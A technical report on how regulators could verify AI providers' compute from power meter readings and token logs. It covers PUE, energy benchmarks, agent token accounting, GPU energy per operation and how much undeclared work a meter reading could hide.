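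### The building meter and power usage effectiveness

The utility's meter covers everything on its supply, including cooling, lighting and losses in the building's electrical equipment. Billing meters for large customers commonly have an accuracy class of 0.2% or 0.5%. The transformers that scale the current and voltage down for the meter add further errors. Utilities typically record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, which is enough to calculate total consumption but would miss almost all second-to-second changes in the chips' activity.

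A verifier could calculate the computers' energy use by dividing the building's energy use by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of building to IT energy that the American pilot surveys covered. If a building uses 1,100 megawatt-hours in a month and its IT equipment uses 1,000, the PUE is 1.1. Meta's engineers planned for a similar ratio, 1.11, when they divided the 3 megawatts available from a main switchboard into 2.7 for IT equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other machinery.

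PUE is an average over a period, usually a year, and it can be wrong for any given month. Suppose the IT equipment uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in both January and July, but the building uses 1,080 in January and 1,200 in July, when hot weather requires more cooling. The average PUE for the two months is 1.14. A verifier who divided each month's total by 1.14 would get 947 megawatt-hours of IT energy for January and 1,053 for July. The errors cancel over the two months, but a verifier who looked only at July would overestimate IT energy by 5%. At Meta's site, cooling power rose in summer and at times exceeded the planned amount.

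The ratio is even less suited to a single workload. Some overhead, such as lighting, is the same whether the servers are busy or not, so an extra job may add less to the building's consumption than the average PUE implies. Google could reasonably use an average PUE to estimate the energy of a typical prompt, because it was spreading the whole overhead across all its work. But one prompt, or one customer's prompts, may not have added that much to the building's consumption.

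What counts as IT equipment is also partly a choice. Fans inside a server normally count, and in Luo's server they used an estimated 133 of 1,406 watts while the server ran a coding agent. Meta's compute racks stand next to racks of cooling equipment that use about 3% as much power as the servers, and the panel sensors measure both. Counting the cooling racks as IT equipment would lower the PUE without saving any electricity.

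A dishonest provider would have the opposite incentive, to report a PUE that was too high. If the building used 1,100 megawatt-hours and the true PUE was 1.1, declaring 1.25 would reduce the apparent IT energy from 1,000 megawatt-hours to 880 and make the other 120 look like cooling. A verifier who relied on the building meter would therefore need to measure the cooling separately, or at least check that the declared PUE was plausible for the site and season.

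### What energy benchmarks measure

Benchmarks of the energy used for AI work all hold conditions steady so that the results are comparable, but they place the meter at different points. Their results therefore may not provide a ready-made conversion between energy and AI work.

ML.ENERGY uses the GPU's own counters to measure the energy it takes to run generative models, once the server is handling a steady flow of requests. The testers choose the model, GPU and set of requests in advance. The measurements leave out startup and idle periods, and the energy used by everything except the GPUs.

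*TokenPowerBench* (2025) covers more of the machine. It combines GPU and processor counters with server and rack readings where they are available, and matches them in time to prefill, decode and idle periods. The tester specifies the model, the prompts and the inference software. The benchmark works with models as large as Llama 3 405B. It needs no specialised meter, so it is cheap to use, but it depends on the hardware's built-in sensors.

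MLPerf Power, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the strictest metering of the three. To test a server, the tester connects an approved external analyser between the server and its power source, does a first run to set the analyser's range, and measures the power drawn during a second run. The rules also fix the model, the dataset and the accuracy the system must reach, and some tests limit response time. A verifier could borrow much of this procedure, particularly the independent analyser.

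The results apply to those test conditions. Luo and colleagues served the same model on the same server at different request rates, and the energy per output token fell from 2.96 joules at one request per second to 0.92 joules at sixteen. A provider's traffic rises and falls throughout the day. These benchmarks also use requests fixed in advance, while an agent's next request depends on the output of its last tool run.

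Repeatable measurements can require unusual test conditions. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, repeats each small piece of work for 5 seconds because NVML samples too slowly to measure it once. It then lets the GPU cool for another 5 seconds, since a warm chip draws a different amount of power. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have made programs run several orders of magnitude longer than normal to get enough samples, which can make the test less realistic. A regulator could use benchmark results to spot an implausible claim about a chip's efficiency, but shouldn't multiply them by a month of traffic.

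### Which meter would suit a regulator?

| Measuring point | What it covers | How often | Known error | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor (NVML) | GPU and its memory | 100 milliseconds, or a one-second average | About 5% per card, up to 70% for one short run | Operator |
| Processor counter (RAPL) | Processor and memory | About 1 millisecond | About 2 watts | Operator |
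| Server sensors (IPMI) | Whole server | 1 second in Luo's tests | Depends on the server | Operator |
| Rack power supply | Whole rack | Every few seconds at Meta | Too high at Meta | Operator |
| Clamp-on probe | One cable | Depends on the logger | Larger than for a shunt | Whoever installs it |
| Laboratory analyser | Whatever it feeds | 100 milliseconds in the H100 test | About 0.2% | Whoever installs it |
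| Building meter | Whole site, including cooling | 15 or 30 minutes | About 0.2% to 0.5%, plus transformers | Utility |

The most detailed readings come from the equipment that the operator controls most. Kimpson and colleagues note that a trustworthy on-chip reading would need tamper-resistant hardware and verified firmware that don't yet exist. The building meter is much harder for the operator to manipulate, but it measures the energy used by the chips and the cooling together.

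The best compromise is probably an external meter that the verifier owns, on the panels or cables that feed the AI racks. It would exclude most of the building's cooling and wouldn't rely on the operator's software. Kimpson and colleagues think that inspectors could add such sensors to existing data centres and physically secure them. The verifier would have to inspect the wiring, because racks often have two power feeds and an operator could run a job on the unmetered one. The verifier could also add the power drawn through the panels to the power used for cooling and compare the total with the building meter. A large gap would suggest that some equipment had a supply the verifier didn't know about.

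The external meter would need to be well calibrated, but not as accurate as a laboratory instrument. Random noise largely averages out over a year, but a constant error does not. If a site's IT equipment draws 50 megawatts all year, a meter that always reads 1% low would miss 4.4 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at one picojoule each. This is more than the EU's training threshold, but the 1% error is much smaller than the uncertainty about the energy per operation. Once the error is well below 1%, the verifier would gain more from securing the meter and checking the wiring than from buying a more precise meter.

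## What do token counts leave out when the user is running an agent?

Token counts give a fairly good estimate of computation when a chatbot softens the tone of an email, but when an agent spends half an hour fixing a failing test, the same number of tokens can correspond to very different amounts of arithmetic and electricity.

### Two operations per parameter

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, which gives the usual estimate:

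C ≈ 2 × N × T

C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens. In their review, *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) note that research on how models scale supports the assumption that computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters.

Only active parameters count because many models are mixtures of experts, which use just a few of their sub-networks for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them per token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. If the request about the email and the reply total 600 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model performs 2 × 27 billion × 600 operations, or about 3.2 × 10¹³. The 35-billion-parameter model, though larger, performs about 3.6 × 10¹², a ninth as many. A verifier would therefore need each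 model's token total and active parameter count, which developers often keep secret.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, ran the same coding agent on both models. The agent processed 2.7 to 2.8 million tokens per task with each, but the GPU used 57 kilojoules with the 27-billion-parameter model and 10 kilojoules with the other. The formula correctly predicts which model uses more energy, but the ratio was 5.6 rather than nine.

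### Long histories and cached tokens

The best evidence on how agents use tokens comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*. They analysed a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026, covering 3.2 million users and about 760 million model calls. In the median call, the model received about 68,000 tokens and generated 247. Users started only 13% of the calls. The agent made the rest by itself, usually after a tool had returned a result. (The abstract gives a total of 95 trillion tokens and the data table about 45 trillion. The lower figure fits the length of the calls better.)

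*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 63,000 of the 68,000 input tokens, or 93%, came from the cache. A provider that applied the formula to every token would declare 13 times as much computation as one that applied it only to the new input and the output.

Neither answer would be right, because the formula ignores most of the work of attention, the part of a model that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. A common approximation is four operations for each earlier token, multiplied by the model's number of layers and by its width. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With 68,000 earlier tokens, attention takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per new token, while the weights take only 1.6 × 10¹⁰. If Copilot used this model, the estimates for the median call would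 be:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Formula, all tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Formula, new input and output only | 8.4 × 10¹³ |
| New input and output, with attention | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Counting every token overestimates the compute by about four times, and counting only the new tokens gives about a third of the real amount. The correction needed also depends on the model's design, since some developers save computation by limiting some layers to part of the history.

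Attention also adds to the energy, because the chip has to fetch the stored results for the whole history each time it generates a token. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted an energy formula to measurements of 13 models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with an average error of about 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that a call with 5,000 new input tokens, 247 output tokens and no history uses 138 joules. With 63,000 cached tokens of history, the same call uses 669 joules, 4.8 times as much. If that history weren't cached, it would use 1,788 joules. The formula leaves out batching, so the ratios are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites measurements in which energy per token also rose with context, roughly tripling for a 70-billion-parameter model as its context grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

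The share of the history that comes from the cache varies a lot. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes one company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 99.3% of 15.31 billion input tokens were cache reads. Multiplying the raw total by a fixed amount of computation per token would count about 140 times as many input tokens as the model processed in full.

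*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. 95.7% of the input came from the cache, but cache misses still made the models reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as were new. Most misses happened when the developer spent so long reading, thinking or typing that the provider deleted the stored results. A long pause can therefore make the next call use much more compute.

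In the Copilot data, the cache supplied on average 90% of the input during the agent's own loop, but only 55% when the user sent a new message and 8% after a switch to another model. For a call with 68,000 input tokens, a fall from 90% to 8% means processing about 63,000 tokens instead of 7,000. An honest provider can correct for this fairly easily because it already records which tokens came from the cache, since it typically charges about a tenth as much for them.

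### Reasoning that users can't see

Providers usually hide most of a model's reasoning but charge for it as output. In the Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, reasoning made up 41% of the output tokens. The Claude Code logs include reasoning in the output total but don't show it separately.

The Copilot data omit reasoning tokens, so the median of 247 output tokens is probably too low. If reasoning made up the same share of output in Copilot as in Codex, the true figure would be about 420. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that each additional output token in the Copilot example uses 2.35 joules, so the missing tokens would add about 400 joules, or 60%, to their figure for the call.

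A customer has no good way to check the hidden count, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoIn*. The customer sees only the prompt, the answer and the number on the bill, and the hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one. The answer's length is a poor guide, since a one-line answer to a maths problem may follow thousands of reasoning tokens. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 had used. The predictions came within 25% of the true number less than a third of the time.

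They propose an independent audit called CoIn. The provider converts the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and commits to the full set cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then inspects a sample and uses a small model to judge whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. In tests, this detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts while revealing less than 4% of the hidden tokens. However, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that such audits are unreliable as long as the provider controls the evidence.

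A compute verifier needs to detect tokens that a provider has left out, whereas CoIn looks for tokens added to increase the bill. A provider could leave tokens out to stay below a compute threshold, and an audit of the tokens it submitted wouldn't reveal the rest. Bills could provide a partial check, because the provider loses money on any tokens it doesn't charge for. But many agent services charge by subscription. One service listed by Sun and colleagues sells a $19 monthly plan with enough credits for two or three complex tasks, so the bill has no token count to compare with. Bills also wouldn't show the tokens a company's own staff use, because no one outside the company pays for them.

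### Computation outside the main model

Some of an agent's work leaves no trace in the main model's token count, and some appears there in a misleading way.

Retries are an example of the second. Tools failed in 9% of the Copilot turns (a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response). The agent then retried with a longer history each time, which could multiply the turn's computation by up to four. The provider's token records should include these calls, but a provider that estimated its computation from the number of user requests would miss them. A call that crashes halfway may not appear on the bill.

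Agents also use helper models. To find relevant documents, a small model typically converts the agent's question into a list of numbers, and software searches an index for passages with similar numbers. *Where Should Agents Live?* estimates the energy of this search separately, because only the passages it finds go into the main model's input. Another kind of helper model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them. Rejected tokens don't appear in the finished reply, even though both models used computation on them.

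Copilot's agent ran about one tool for every model call, and most tools, such as file searches and test suites, run on ordinary processors. Running a test suite isn't inference, so a provider would be right to leave it out of an inference total. But if the tests run in the provider's data centre, the building meter includes their electricity, and the verifier has to subtract it.

The GPU may be idle while a tool runs. In the logs from Claude Code and Codex, 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. A busy provider can use these gaps to serve other customers. If a server is reserved for one agent, its chips keep drawing some power while they produce no tokens.

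### An agent that used 63 times the energy per token

Luo and colleagues measured the combined effect of all this on their server with two Blackwell GPUs. They had an agent attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, worked on one task at a time and ran its tools on the same server.

The average task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. That is about 35 minutes at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. The GPUs accounted for only 56% of the power and the CPUs for 24%.

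The agent used 58,383 millijoules of system energy per output token, 63 times the 920 millijoules the same server used when it was saturated with chat requests.

Most of that gap probably comes from the loss of batching rather than from the agent's way of working. Luo and colleagues also gave the model maths problems one at a time, without tools, and this took about 29,800 millijoules per output token, 32 times the figure for chat and about half the figure for the agent. The loss of batching is therefore associated with a factor of roughly 32, and the agent's way of working with a factor of only about 2. This split is approximate, because the longest maths answers averaged over 10,000 tokens and the chat replies only about 400. Still, a provider with thousands of customers could avoid much of the 32-fold increase by batching one programmer's calls with other people's.

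The power readings show why the batch is so important:

| Workload | Server power | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 1,406 W | about 24 | 58.4 J |
| Maths, one problem at a time | about 1,430 W | about 48 | 29.8 J |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

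The coding agent and the busiest chat service drew almost the same power, although their output in tokens per second differed by a factor of 62. For chat alone, as the request rate rose from 1 to 16 per second, output increased 3.7 times, but GPU power rose by only 21%. Between 4 and 16 requests per second, output grew by 29% and GPU power by about 1%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the agent's high figure to the lack of batching, its growing history and the time it spends on tools. Tool time seems to explain fairly little. The two GPUs together drew about 800 watts during inference and 150 while a tool was running. They averaged 785, so they can't have spent much time waiting for tools. Processing the growing history is a more likely reason why the agent produced tokens at half the speed of the maths run.

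Dividing by output tokens also makes the agent look less efficient, because the energy includes processing the input but the token count doesn't. The single agent that Cho and colleagues tested processed about 176 tokens in total for each one it generated. If Luo's agent had the same mix, it would have used about 0.33 joules per token processed. That is less than the 0.92 joules per output token for busy chat, although the chat figure would also fall if it counted input tokens.

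Energy per task is also an unreliable unit. Cho's agent used 57 kilojoules per task, about a fiftieth of Luo's figure, on the same benchmark and with a model of the same size. Luo's agent generated over three times as many tokens, judging by its energy per token. Cho and colleagues also counted only the GPU's energy during model calls and subtracted its idle power. They ran the model on a B200, a data-centre chip with much faster memory, and stored its weights in half as many bits. Both results may be accurate, but a regulator who used either as the standard energy for fixing a bug would badly misjudge how much the other agent used.

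### Fewer tokens, more energy

A developer can also divide a task among several agents. Cho and colleagues compared their single agent with two such systems. In HyperAgent, a planner hands work to separate agents that find the relevant code, edit it and run the tests. BOAD has an orchestrator with two assistants. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the averages per task were:

| System | All tokens | Output tokens | GPU energy |
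|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.71 million | 15,400 | 57 kJ |
| BOAD | 3.30 million | 24,300 | 89 kJ |
| HyperAgent | 1.59 million | 35,400 | 122 kJ |

HyperAgent processed the fewest tokens and used the most energy. Its agents kept reading the same files and writing out their findings for each other, and generated tokens take far more energy than input. Cho and colleagues estimate that a B200 uses about 2 millijoules for a cached token, 34 for a new input token and 3,512 for an output token, although the token formula gives the same amount of arithmetic for the last two.

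The gap is probably smaller for a busy provider than these figures suggest. Cho and colleagues read the GPU's energy counter at the start and end of each call, which works best when the chip handles one call at a time. Batching would spread the energy used to fetch the weights over many output tokens.

Cutting input tokens can even increase energy use. When Cho and colleagues removed old tool results from HyperAgent's history, the agent's output fell slightly, from 35,400 tokens to 34,000, but its energy use rose from 122 to 136 kilojoules. They attribute increases like this to agents searching again for information they had lost. The cache may also have contributed, since editing the history invalidates the cached results for everything after the edit.

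Prices are a poor substitute for these measurements. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), for instance, takes an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, and divides it between input and output according to providers' prices. In Zhu's logs, cached tokens account for 60% of the cost at list prices and output tokens for 11%. With Cho's energy figures for the 27-billion-parameter model, cached tokens would account for about 13% of the energy and output tokens for 78%. The models in the logs are different and their providers use batching, so the true shares probably differ from both. But a method based on prices could easily attribute most of the energy to the wrong tokens.

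*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison across five software tasks, six models and three kinds of hardware. Multi-agent setups used 6.36 times as much energy on average as a single query to the same model and took 6.07 times as long, so average power hardly changed, much as on Luo's server. The extra energy often didn't improve accuracy, since the single query had the highest average accuracy in four of the five tasks.

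Bahi and colleagues suggest, without having taken measurements, that agents multiply energy use by ten to several thousand, depending on how many model and tool calls they make. Astekin's average is below that range. But the coding tasks in the Copilot data involve many more calls than a typical small experiment, so no single multiplier would suit both.

Customers who count only their own prompts may make larger errors. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models the electricity that Australian universities use through AI services. Multiplying the number of visible prompts by the energy of a typical query missed 70% of the modelled total at present levels of use, and 93% in a 2030 scenario with heavy agent use. Some of the shortfall came from agent and tool calls that users don't see. The rest came from a small number of very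 demanding requests; the top 10% of requests used around 60% of the electricity. The percentages are rough because the model has many assumed inputs, but the Copilot data have a similar long tail.

### When better records would be enough

Token counts can track energy use well when everything else stays the same. In Luo's maths tests, turning on the model's reasoning mode lengthened the average answer to a competition problem from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens, and energy use rose in almost exactly the same proportion. Cho and colleagues found that, for a given model and chip, the numbers of new input, cached and output tokens explained 98% to 99% of the variation in GPU energy between calls. A new input token took nearly five times as much energy on an older A100 as on a B200, so the verifier would have to repeat the calibration for each combination of model and chip.

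Better records could therefore correct most of the error in an honest provider's estimate of how many operations it ran. For each call, the provider would log the model, the three token counts with reasoning tokens included, and whether the call finished. The verifier would also need the design of each model, including helper models, to calculate how many operations attention required.

| Missing from a simple token count | Would better records fix the count of operations? | Would they fix the energy estimate? |
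|---|---|---|
| Attention over long histories | Yes, with the model's design | Partly, after calibration |
| Cached tokens | Yes | Partly, after calibration |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the provider is honest | Partly, after calibration |
| Retries and helper models | Yes, if the provider logs every call | Partly, after calibration |
| Tool runs | Not needed for inference | No |
| Idle waiting | Not needed, as it involves no arithmetic | No |
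| Batch size | Not needed, as it hardly changes the arithmetic | Only with a record of each batch |

The energy used during tool runs and idle time depends on what the machines were doing between model calls, so the provider has to measure it at the hardware. The provider also has to measure batching's effect on energy use at the hardware, unless it records which calls ran together.

A verifier who suspects that the provider has left calls out of the log also needs evidence from the hardware, because even a better log could omit them. A power meter provides only part of that evidence. Luo's server drew about 1,400 watts at both 24 and 1,494 tokens a second, so a provider could add a lot of undeclared work to a half-empty batch with little effect on the reading.

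## How much computation does a given amount of energy imply?

To convert a meter reading into a number of operations, a verifier has to divide the total energy by the energy each operation uses, which varies a lot even on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation for the same matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's A100, which dates from 2020. The same amount of energy could therefore correspond to about 25 times as much computation at one setting as at another.

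### Where the formula comes from

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a little electrical capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the supply voltage. The standard formula for a chip's power draw is

P = a × K × V² × f + P₀

Here K is the capacitance of the chip's logic, a is the fraction of it that switches in one clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, f is the number of cycles per second, and P₀ is again the overhead power. If the chip completes n operations per cycle, its speed F is n × f operations per second. Replacing f with F/n gives the relation that Kimpson and colleagues use, and shows what r consists of:

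P = r × F + P₀, where r = a × (K/n) × V²

The clock speed cancels out, so the energy per operation, r, depends on how much circuitry each operation switches and at what voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so speed still affects r indirectly. Summed over a month, the metered energy E and the number of operations C are related by E = r × C + E₀, with r averaged over all the operations the chip performed.

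To test this on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues ran more and more copies of one calculation within a ten-second period. The energy used rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of copies (R² above 0.999). Other calculations gave equally straight lines, but with different slopes. The formula therefore works well for one kind of calculation at a time, and a verifier needs to know which kind ran to know which slope to use.

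### Format, data, memory and voltage

For their main test, Kimpson and colleagues had the A100 multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. Each multiplication takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations whatever the settings, so they could divide the measured energy by a known number of operations.

Number format affected the energy per operation far more than any other factor. A number in an AI model may take up 32, 16 or 8 bits. Longer formats are more precise, but multiplying them takes more circuitry. Switching from 8-bit integers, which used the least energy, to full 32-bit numbers, which used the most, multiplied the energy per operation by 13.5 when nothing else changed.

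Part of that increase probably comes from where the arithmetic happens. The A100 does full 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose cores and shorter formats on tensor cores, which are built to multiply matrices. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of GPU energy use, assumes that a 16-bit operation on the A100 takes 0.70 picojoules on the tensor cores and 12.97 on the general-purpose cores, an 18-fold difference within the same format. Language models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, so the 19.5-picojoule figure is possible for the chip but unlikely to be the average for an AI service.

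Newer chips offer number formats that the A100 test didn't cover. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 46 watts for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic on a Blackwell chip and 16.75 watts for 4-bit. These are power readings, so they give the energy saved per operation only if the chip ran both formats at the same speed. Still, they suggest that the low end of the range for energy per operation is falling.

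Energy use also depends on the values of the numbers being multiplied, because a transistor that doesn't change state uses very little energy. On the A100, energy use varied by a factor of 1.88 depending on the values, and was lowest for zeros. Several kinds of irregular data, including random numbers meant to resemble those in a real model, required about the same energy, near the top of the range. An honest provider's work is therefore probably near the top as well.

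Other tests also found a large effect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so it used roughly 74% more energy per operation. In another study it cites, the values changed power by nearly 40%. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of up to 100 watts on the newer H100 and H200, which have a 700-watt limit.

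In the A100 test, the energy used per operation varied by only 4% depending on where the chip kept its data. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it, so fetching adds little energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues expect data location to have a much larger effect on work that relies more on memory, and it does for language models.

They couldn't vary the voltage because the computing centre didn't let them set the chip's clock. They estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, assuming the voltage varies by about 10% either way (1.1² / 0.9² ≈ 1.5). Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that, on newer GPUs, the voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds but climbs steeply near the top speed, so running near the top speed takes more energy per operation. When Ujeniya and colleagues raised the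 power limit from 500 to 700 watts, each extra 100 watts made matrix multiplication only about 10% faster, which implies that an operation takes about 16% more energy at 700 watts than at 500.

A lower power limit doesn't always save energy. On Luo and colleagues' server with two Blackwell GPUs, cutting each GPU's limit from 400 to 300 watts multiplied the server's energy per token by 2.5 when it solved maths problems one at a time, because the chips slowed down so much. With four chat requests arriving per second, the same cut reduced energy per token by 4%. A verifier who knew the power limit would still need to know the workload.

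The measured energy per operation on the A100 ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers and the most favourable data, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers and the least favourable data. At 16 bits, it ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

The overhead is uncertain as well. An idle A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had loaded and 96.2 watts just after finishing a heavy job. After allowing 5% for errors in the chip's sensor, Kimpson and colleagues put the overhead between 59.8 and 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts per card. A meter measures only total power, so the verifier can't tell how much overhead to subtract.

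### Ten gigawatt-hours in a month

Suppose a site's servers use 10 gigawatt-hours in a month, or 3.6 × 10¹³ joules, and all its GPUs are A100s doing matrix arithmetic continuously. If the GPUs account for 55% to 59% of that energy, as on Luo's server, they use between 1.98 × 10¹³ and 2.12 × 10¹³ joules.

The verifier can divide this directly by the A100 rates. Kimpson and colleagues calculated those rates by dividing the total energy a busy card used by the number of operations it performed, so they already include the card's idle power.

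| What the verifier knows | Energy per operation | Operations in the month |
|---|---|---|
| All the work was 16-bit | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Nothing about the format | 0.786 to 19.5 pJ | 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a convenient point of comparison. Even a verifier who knows the format can't tell from the meter whether the total is above or below 10²⁵. A more accurate meter wouldn't help, because the calculation already treats the 10 gigawatt-hours as exact.

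Counting the chips would help a little. At 400 watts each, about 20,000 A100s would use this much energy. The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 20,000 of them could do at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. That limit lowers the top of the 16-bit range, but 10²⁵ is still within it.

If the chips were idle for part of the month, the verifier would have to subtract the overhead for that time. An uncertainty of 41.2 watts on each of 20,000 cards comes to about 590 megawatt-hours over a full month, enough for 1 to 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the 16-bit rates.

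### Decode does less arithmetic per joule

The A100 rates come from large matrix multiplications on an older chip. Prefill is fairly similar work, but in decode a much larger share of the energy goes to fetching weights from memory.

The component costs that Karfakis and colleagues use show how much this matters. On an A100, fetching one byte from main memory takes about 105 picojoules, 150 times the energy of a 16-bit operation on the matrix units. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each token. Decoding for one user therefore fetches about one byte per operation. If the chip serves a batch of B users together, they share the fetch:

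energy per operation ≈ 0.70 + 105/B picojoules

The formula gives about 106 picojoules for one user, 7.3 for 16 users and 2.3 for 64. With 150 users, fetching takes as much energy as arithmetic. The formula leaves out idle power, on-chip memory and the cached history of each conversation, so actual energy use is higher.

The H100 is similar to the A100. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules for each 16-bit operation and 11.68 for each bit fetched, or about 93 per byte. Arithmetic takes about a quarter less energy than on the A100 and fetching about a tenth less, so fetching accounts for a slightly larger share of the energy for the same work.

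Luo's measurements show the same pattern on a real server. With one maths problem at a time, the two GPUs used about 17.5 joules per output token. Their 27-billion-parameter model needs about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, not counting attention, so each operation took about 324 picojoules. With 16 chat requests arriving per second, the GPUs used 0.54 joules per output token, or about 10 picojoules per operation. (The chat figure is somewhat too high, because it includes the energy for reading the prompts but not the operations.)

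At those rates, the same 10 gigawatt-hours would correspond to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for the busy chat service and 6 × 10²² for the maths problems. The comparison is rough because Luo's GPUs are not A100s, but both totals are well below the 9 × 10²⁴ operations that the verifier would have taken as the minimum for 16-bit work.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of GPU power readings, shows that energy per output token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. The arithmetic per token hardly changes with batch size, so the energy per operation must have fallen by about as much. Batch size has a larger effect than any other factor discussed here, and it depends partly on how many customers are online.

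Batching helps less with long conversations. The chip can fetch the weights once for the whole batch, but it usually has to fetch each user's history separately. For a typical call from a coding agent with its history in the cache, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that the history accounts for 86% of the energy. A provider that moves from short chats to agents could therefore do fewer operations per joule even if its batches stay the same size.

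### Which operations count?

Small batches also make it unclear what the verifier is counting. A GPU's matrix units process numbers in blocks of fixed size. If a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running Llama 3.1 8B in small batches performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed.

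The meter records the energy used on padding, and Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the hardware executes. A provider that calculates its compute from tokens and parameters counts only useful operations, so the two counts could differ by a factor of 64 even if both are correct.

The choice also changes how wasteful decode appears. If the chip performs 64 operations for each useful one, the 105 picojoules used for fetching come to about 1.6 picojoules per executed operation. That would put single-user decode much closer to the A100's 16-bit range, although the chip would be doing no more useful work.

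A rule would therefore have to cover padding as well as repeated calculations. Counting useful operations seems better if the purpose is to estimate what a model can do, since multiplying zeros doesn't make it more capable. Executed operations correspond more closely to metered energy. If the rule counts useful operations, the verifier will need the batch sizes as well as the energy.

### How much undeclared work could a reading cover?

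Kimpson and colleagues also ask how much work a provider could leave undeclared without making the meter reading look too high. They express this as a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the declared format if it ran at top speed for the whole period. A result of 0.5 means the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to half that capacity.

Energy sets one limit, because undeclared work can draw only on the gap between the most energy that the declared work and the overhead could plausibly have used and the amount they did use. As a fraction of capacity, it can be at most

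(h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀/F_max) / r_extra

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. For 16-bit work on the A100, r_high and r_low are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules. The overhead range ΔP₀ is 41.2 watts, and dividing it by the top speed, F_max, gives 0.13 picojoules per operation. The last term, r_extra, is the least energy that one more operation can take. Kimpson and colleagues measured it at 0.51 picojoules, which is lower than the 0.786 above because a machine that is already on doesn't use any more idle power when it does an extra operation. The limit is then

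(1.09h + 0.13) / 0.51

The other limit is time, because undeclared work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The A100's top speed is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers, so the undeclared work can be at most 2 × (1 − h).

As the declared work increases, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. They meet at 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity, when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. This is the worst case for a verifier who has the energy reading and knows the format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the operations it counts are 8-bit.

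The true figure may be lower than 1.16, because the calculation sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once, and perhaps no real workload could do that. Kimpson and colleagues also ran tests on an A100 to see how much undeclared work could pass a meter check. The most they achieved was 0.41 of capacity, with declared work taking up about 22%. At that level of declared work the formula allows 0.72, so it was fairly pessimistic there. For a verifier who knows the format, the worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

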